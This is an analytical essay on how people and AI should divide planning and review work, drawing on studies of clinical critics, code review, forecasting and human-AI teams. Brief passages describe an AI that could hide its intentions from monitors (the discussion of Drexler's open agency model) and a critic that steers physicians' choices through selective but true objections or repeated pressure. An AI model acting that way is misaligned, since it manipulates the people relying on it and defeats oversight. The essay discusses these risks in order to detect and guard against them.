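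Hospitals could collect some of this evidence without a trial. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off to maintain skill, and separate audits of how people perform with and without it. The audits would also show whether skill was falling. If the critic prevents real errors, patients treated while it is off lose its protection. Testing staff on old cases with known answers would avoid this, though they may be more careful with a test case than with a real order late in a long shift.

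## Should people remain the proposers once AI plans better?

Keeping up people's planning skills is harder to justify if their plans no longer improve the result. The designers of the 1980s had physicians propose first partly because the programs' knowledge had gaps. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that frontier AI has since passed documented expert baselines on a broad range of cognitive tasks that are bounded, well specified and possible to score. Treating an injured patient rarely meets all three conditions. But where AI plans better, having the person go first has disadvantages that it didn't have when the alternative was MYCIN.

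### What a weaker proposer costs

Suppose a dispatcher plans a nine-hour van route with 20 stops. A critic points out that swapping two stops would save 20 minutes. An AI planning from scratch would have started at the other end of town and finished in seven hours. The critic could suggest that route too, but then the dispatcher has spent half an hour on a plan she will throw away. Her plan may also influence the AI's, as happened when doctors entered their diagnoses before the model gave its own.

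A team that insisted on people writing the first version of a software change would also lose much of the speed of AI, which can write one in minutes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The share of pull requests labeled as AI-authored rose from almost none to about 90%, and output per developer had nearly doubled after ten months. A pull request is a crude unit of output, but the added ones were larger and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes.

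People also struggled to keep pace as reviewers. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

If the company started with 1,000 pull requests a month, these figures imply that people commented on 390 at first and about 650 later. The number that no person reviewed rose from 110 to about 990. So people reviewed more code than before, but they approved most of the additional pull requests without comment or did not review them.

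He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, and the changes labeled as AI-authored may tend to be safer ones.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in AI projects from 224 organizations, another person reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI use. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The review rate fell below 30% for what the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents at once. In a separate sample, *On Autopilot?*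 (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review.

Pace is therefore a good reason to let AI propose plans, but also a reason to doubt that people will check them.

### Counting the errors

The earlier example of a critic's remaining error had a physician who gets 10% of her plans wrong and a critic that flags 80% of those. She corrects three-quarters of the errors it flags, and 4.45% of her final plans are wrong. A similar formula covers the reverse arrangement, in which AI writes the plan and she reviews it:

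- *m* is the share of the AI's plans that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of those wrong plans that she corrects.
- *g* is the share of the AI's sound plans that she spoils.

The error that remains is

E = m(1 − d) + (1 − m)g

If the physician corrects one in five of the AI's errors and spoils one in 50 of its sound plans, the remaining error is 4.45% when the AI's own error rate, *m*, is about 3.1%. On these figures, it is better for the AI to propose first only if it is wrong less than a third as often as the physician.

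That comparison understates the critic's ability, because an AI that plans so well should also be better at finding faults. If the critic catches 98% of the person's errors instead of 80%, the final error rate falls to 3.1%. To do as well by proposing first, the AI could be wrong only about 1.4% of the time.

| Arrangement | Wrong plans left per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Physician alone | 100 |
| Physician proposes, critic catches 80% of errors | 44.5 |
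| Physician proposes, critic catches 98% of errors | 31 |
| AI proposes and is wrong 3% of the time, physician reviews | 43.4 |
| AI proposes and is wrong 1% of the time, physician reviews | 27.8 |
| AI alone, wrong 3% of the time | 30 |
| AI alone, wrong 1% of the time | 10 |

In the table, the physician's review makes a good AI worse. She improves on the AI only if she corrects more of its plans than she spoils. With these values of *d* and *g*, that happens only when the AI is wrong more than 9% of the time. If the AI is wrong on 3% of 1,000 plans, she corrects 6 of the 30 errors and spoils about 19 of the 970 sound plans.

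However good the critic is, a physician who ignores a quarter of its correct criticisms will leave at least 25 errors in 1,000 plans. If she acted on 95% of them, about 11 errors would remain with the critic that catches 98% of her errors. So once the critic is good, the most valuable improvement is getting people to act on sound criticism more often. In the randomized trial in Nairobi, clinical officers often failed to act fully on sound alerts.

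The critic's catch rate also depends on whether the AI and the physician make the same mistakes. Suppose the AI is wrong in 30 cases out of 1,000 and the physician in 100. If 20 of the AI's errors are the same as hers, a critic that compares her plan with the AI's can catch at most 80 of her 100 errors, even though the AI is right 97% of the time.

### When the AI is the stronger one

The values of *d* and *g* above are invented, but experiments suggest that people often lower a strong AI's performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

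The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was 73% accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the AI by itself. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

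Most of those experiments used older AI. In an update covering only generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, again found that people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the studies, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only a small part of that work. But the pattern matches the first analysis, which covered almost entirely different studies.

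These averages don't show whether people should propose first. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after getting input from the AI, and the analysis didn't separate critics from advisers. The results also cover scores on experimental tasks, not years of work.

In both analyses, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people and AI each do the parts of the work they are better at. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance. Their average gain over the better of the person or the AI alone was 0.22 standard deviations, with too much uncertainty to rule out a loss. In the 2026 update, some division of labor was associated with better results, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could reflect other differences between the experiments. Partial automation did worse than the critic in the blood-bank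 pilot, which is a reason for caution. Dividing the work probably helps when the machine is reliable at its part and hurts when its failures go unnoticed.

### Does the person know something the machine doesn't?

A physician who makes worse plans than an AI overall may still know something it doesn't, such as that a patient looks much sicker than his test results suggest. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) provides a statistical test for whether experts use information that an algorithm lacks. Suppose two patients have the same values on everything the algorithm uses, and a physician admits one and sends the other home. If she were going only by those values, swapping her two decisions would make them no less accurate on average. The test makes many such swaps and checks whether accuracy falls. For patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract, the test found evidence that emergency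 physicians were using information that a standard risk score lacked.

The method compares physicians with a particular algorithm, so a positive result against a simple risk score doesn't mean that physicians have information beyond what a language model could get from their notes. A hospital would have to repeat the test with each new system. A positive result also shows only that the person has something to contribute. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes a related check that estimates how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with the AI's information and the person's decisions than with the AI's information alone.

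Other studies count the cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), two language models trained for the task and a panel of 48 experts judged 89 research pitches in management. The AI and the experts were both right on 24, only the AI on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. The AI was right 62.9% of the time. Someone who always knew which to believe would have reached 77.5%, but nobody had a rule for choosing. Someone guessing at random would also be right on some of the pitches the AI got wrong, so the 13 don't prove that the experts knew something the AI didn't.

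Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested several rules for choosing between a person's answer and a model's. They gave questions on general knowledge, long documents, deception and other subjects to people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, while the majority answer among people was correct on 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9%. The best basic rule used how confident each was, but it raised accuracy only to 69.3% because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The participants were not experts, so this is weak evidence about surgeons or engineers, but it shows that a machine's confidence may be a poor guide to when a person should take over.

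People also have values that the machine can't look up. A patient with cancer who plays the violin might prefer a treatment with a slightly lower chance of survival because it won't damage the nerves in his hands. His physician can tell the AI about the violin and let it do the planning, so this isn't a good reason for her to write the whole plan. But people often discover their requirements only when they look at a proposal, as Fischer and colleagues found with kitchen design clients, so they need to be able to change their instructions after seeing what the machine produced.

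### Understanding the plan and answering for it

Proposing also gives people an understanding of the case that they can use to judge the machine. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that human review can't work as promised when general-purpose AI automates the analysis itself. To find an error in the analysis, a reviewer has to know the right analysis already or work it out herself. If she works it out every time, the AI saves little work.

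Having people propose seems right for a long summary of evidence in a criminal case, where a reviewer can't tell what is missing without reading the evidence. It's too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A blood-bank technologist can check whether a proposed antibody explains every reaction in less time than it takes to identify the antibody, and programmers can check code by running tests. The case for having people propose is strongest where no quick check exists.

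Having people propose also makes it clearer who is responsible. A physician can usually explain why she chose a plan she wrote. If she instead approves 200 AI plans in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, and it seems unfair to blame her for a fault she had little chance of finding. Hospitals could instead hold themselves or the AI's developer responsible for certain kinds of plan. They would also have to weigh clear responsibility against the number of errors. In the table, a physician with the weaker critic leaves about 15 more wrong plans per 1,000 than an AI that works alone and is wrong 3% of the time. I would not expect patients to accept that just so that somebody can be held responsible.

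The table may make the AI look safer than it is, though. Its error rate was measured on tested cases and may be higher on cases nobody foresaw. If many hospitals use the same model, its errors can also fall on the same kind of patient in all of them, whereas physicians' errors are more varied. A hospital should therefore look at which patients receive the AI's wrong plans, as well as how many do.

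### Independent proposals

Having the person and the AI plan separately, then comparing their plans, keeps the person's judgment without letting it influence the AI's. Suppose the physician is wrong 10% of the time and the AI 3%, and their errors are unrelated. In every 1,000 cases, both are wrong in 3 and exactly one is wrong in 124. If a second physician settles those 124 disagreements correctly 90% of the time, about 15 errors remain, compared with 30 for the AI alone.

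However, if the second physician sided with the AI every time, she would be right in 78% of the disagreements. She has to beat that figure to add anything, and the plan takes two physicians' time. There is also less to gain if the AI and the first physician tend to be wrong about the same patients. If 20 of the AI's 30 errors are on cases that the first physician also gets wrong, even a perfect judge of the disagreements could remove only the other 10.

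Evidence on this comes mostly from forecasting. In a tournament on new ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combining a person's predictions with a language model's never did better than the model alone, even when the best human forecaster was paired with the best model. The tournament combined the forecasts after both had made them, so it doesn't show how people and models would have done if they had discussed their reasons.

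Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, explain mathematically why combining can be hard. If a forecaster knows exactly how accurate an AI is, any new information in its forecasts can improve hers. If she is unsure, she can guarantee an improvement only under stricter conditions. It is enough that the AI's forecasts have some minimum relationship with the truth and that its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as hers. If the errors do tend to go the same way, she needs

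γ < δv

Here γ is the largest covariance she thinks possible between her errors and the AI's, where covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together. δ is the smallest covariance she thinks possible between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and *v* is the share of the variation in her forecasts that is error. If δ is 0.5 and *v* is 0.4, then γ has to be below 0.2. If her forecasts are more accurate, *v* is smaller, so the limit on γ is lower.

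Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with language models' on real benchmarks and found that their errors tended to go in the same direction. Telling the model to look for factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. Shared errors also limit a comparative critic, which can't find a mistake it would have made itself.

### People set the goals and AI offers several plans

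In another design, people state the goals and constraints and AI does the planning. The dispatcher could say that the hospital must get its delivery by nine and that the new driver should stay off the highway. The AI would offer three routes, each with objections from a separate critic, and she would choose one. Layton and colleagues suggested something similar for pilots choosing a route around a storm.

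In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler describes an arrangement like this for large tasks, such as building a factory or developing a drug. People give goals to several AI models, which produce varied plans. Independent critics help compare the plans and choose among them. Other AI systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with limited budgets and deadlines, while separate monitors check the results and prompt revisions. Drexler's main concern is safety. A single powerful system that plans and acts could hide its intentions, while plans that pass between separate systems must be readable by other systems and, to some extent, by people.

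Commenters on Drexler's post thought that the organization he described might be too slow to compete with a faster AI, and that its parts might still work toward bad ends, such as getting a larger budget. Another reader answered that AI could do the evaluation too. That would speed up the organization by removing people from most of the choices. Drexler's model can include a person who studies every plan or one who only writes the original request, so it doesn't specify how much people should do.

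The critics also need to be actually independent of the model that wrote the plan. If the same model writes the plan and the objections, it may overlook the same fault twice. A hospital could test this by planting faults in AI plans, then counting how many the model that wrote each plan finds and how many a different company's model finds.

People who are offered several plans may not notice when all of them are bad. Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were right and by only 5.3 where they were wrong, and chance could explain that smaller rise. People improved mostly by adopting good suggestions.

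### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes that the machine should give evidence for and against the options a person is considering, usually without recommending one. His idea is similar to the one behind ATTENDING, which a different Miller, an anesthesiologist, built. Tim Miller describes two friends who give advice. Bluster always says what the right decision is and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you propose and tells you what supports it and what counts against it. Miller calls Prudence's approach "evaluative AI" and thinks it suits important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider.

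Prudence is effectively a critic, but she also comments on options the person hasn't chosen. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working system of this kind, which shows the evidence in an image for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Others saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction. When the AI was wrong, the first group's answers matched its prediction 74% of the time and the second group's 53%. When it was right, the first group gave a different answer 18% of the time and the second group 24%. The two groups took about the same time, and the second group's judgments were slightly better overall.

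The AI was wrong on half of the questions, which favors any design that makes people less likely to follow it. If the same rates held for more accurate systems, showing evidence alone would lead to fewer errors only when the AI was wrong at least 24% of the time, so the best arrangement can change as AI improves. The participants were not experts, and a physician given the evidence might correct more of the AI's errors.

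*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a set of words contained a particular theme, with simulated AI help that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present, while those who only explored the evidence kept about the same standard as people without AI. Exploring the evidence also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for people who received only a recommendation.

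People with more knowledge of the task told real themes from false ones more accurately, but the recommendations lowered their standard of evidence as much as they did for people with less knowledge. A lower standard isn't always worse, and people without AI were rather cautious. It matters when one kind of error is more harmful than the other, as when accusing an innocent person is worse than missing a guilty one. A hospital or police force that measured only accuracy would not notice that the standard had dropped.

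### How a critic could steer the person's plan

A critic that never proposes anything can still influence what people do. Suppose two drugs are equally good, and physicians choose each for 500 of 1,000 patients. Whenever a physician proposes the first drug, the critic mentions a real risk, but it never mentions an equally serious risk of the second drug. If physicians switch one in five of the patients who would have received the first drug, 400 patients get the first drug and 600 get the second. Every comment was true, so a physician who checked each one would find nothing wrong.

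This could happen because a drug company had influenced the critic, or by accident if the developers had better data on one drug's side effects. ATTENDING's comparison of thiopental with ketamine was one-sided in the same way. A critic can also steer people by repeating an objection until they give in, or by placing one alternative first.

Showing people the evidence doesn't fully protect them, because the machine still selects or weighs it. In a follow-up to the house-price experiment, Le and colleagues had people explain their answers. For one house, the evidence pointed strongly to the wrong price, and everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose the wrong one. This was an error in the model, but a dishonest system could produce the same effect on purpose.

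A more persuasive critic also isn't necessarily more useful. In the original example with the weaker critic, suppose that better arguments lead the physician to act on 95% of correct criticisms instead of 75%. If they also lead her to spoil half of the sound plans that the critic wrongly flags, instead of one in ten, her final error rate rises slightly, to 4.65%. A persuasive critic helps only if its correct criticisms become more convincing than its mistaken ones. Requiring the critic to quote the patient's record might help with this.

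If the person proposes first, investigators can detect steering by comparing her original plan with what she did. If the hospital records both, it can see whether physicians proposed the two drugs equally often but ended up favoring one. It can also swap the drugs in otherwise identical plans and check whether the critic objects equally often. When the machine advises first, nobody records what the physician would have chosen alone.

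Comparing physicians' first and last plans becomes less reliable over time, because physicians learn to anticipate the critic, as the designers of telephone menus did. After a year, they may propose the second drug in 600 cases before the critic comments, and the record will show no change between the first and last plans in those cases. To detect the critic's influence, the hospital would need to compare their proposals with those of physicians who have never used it.
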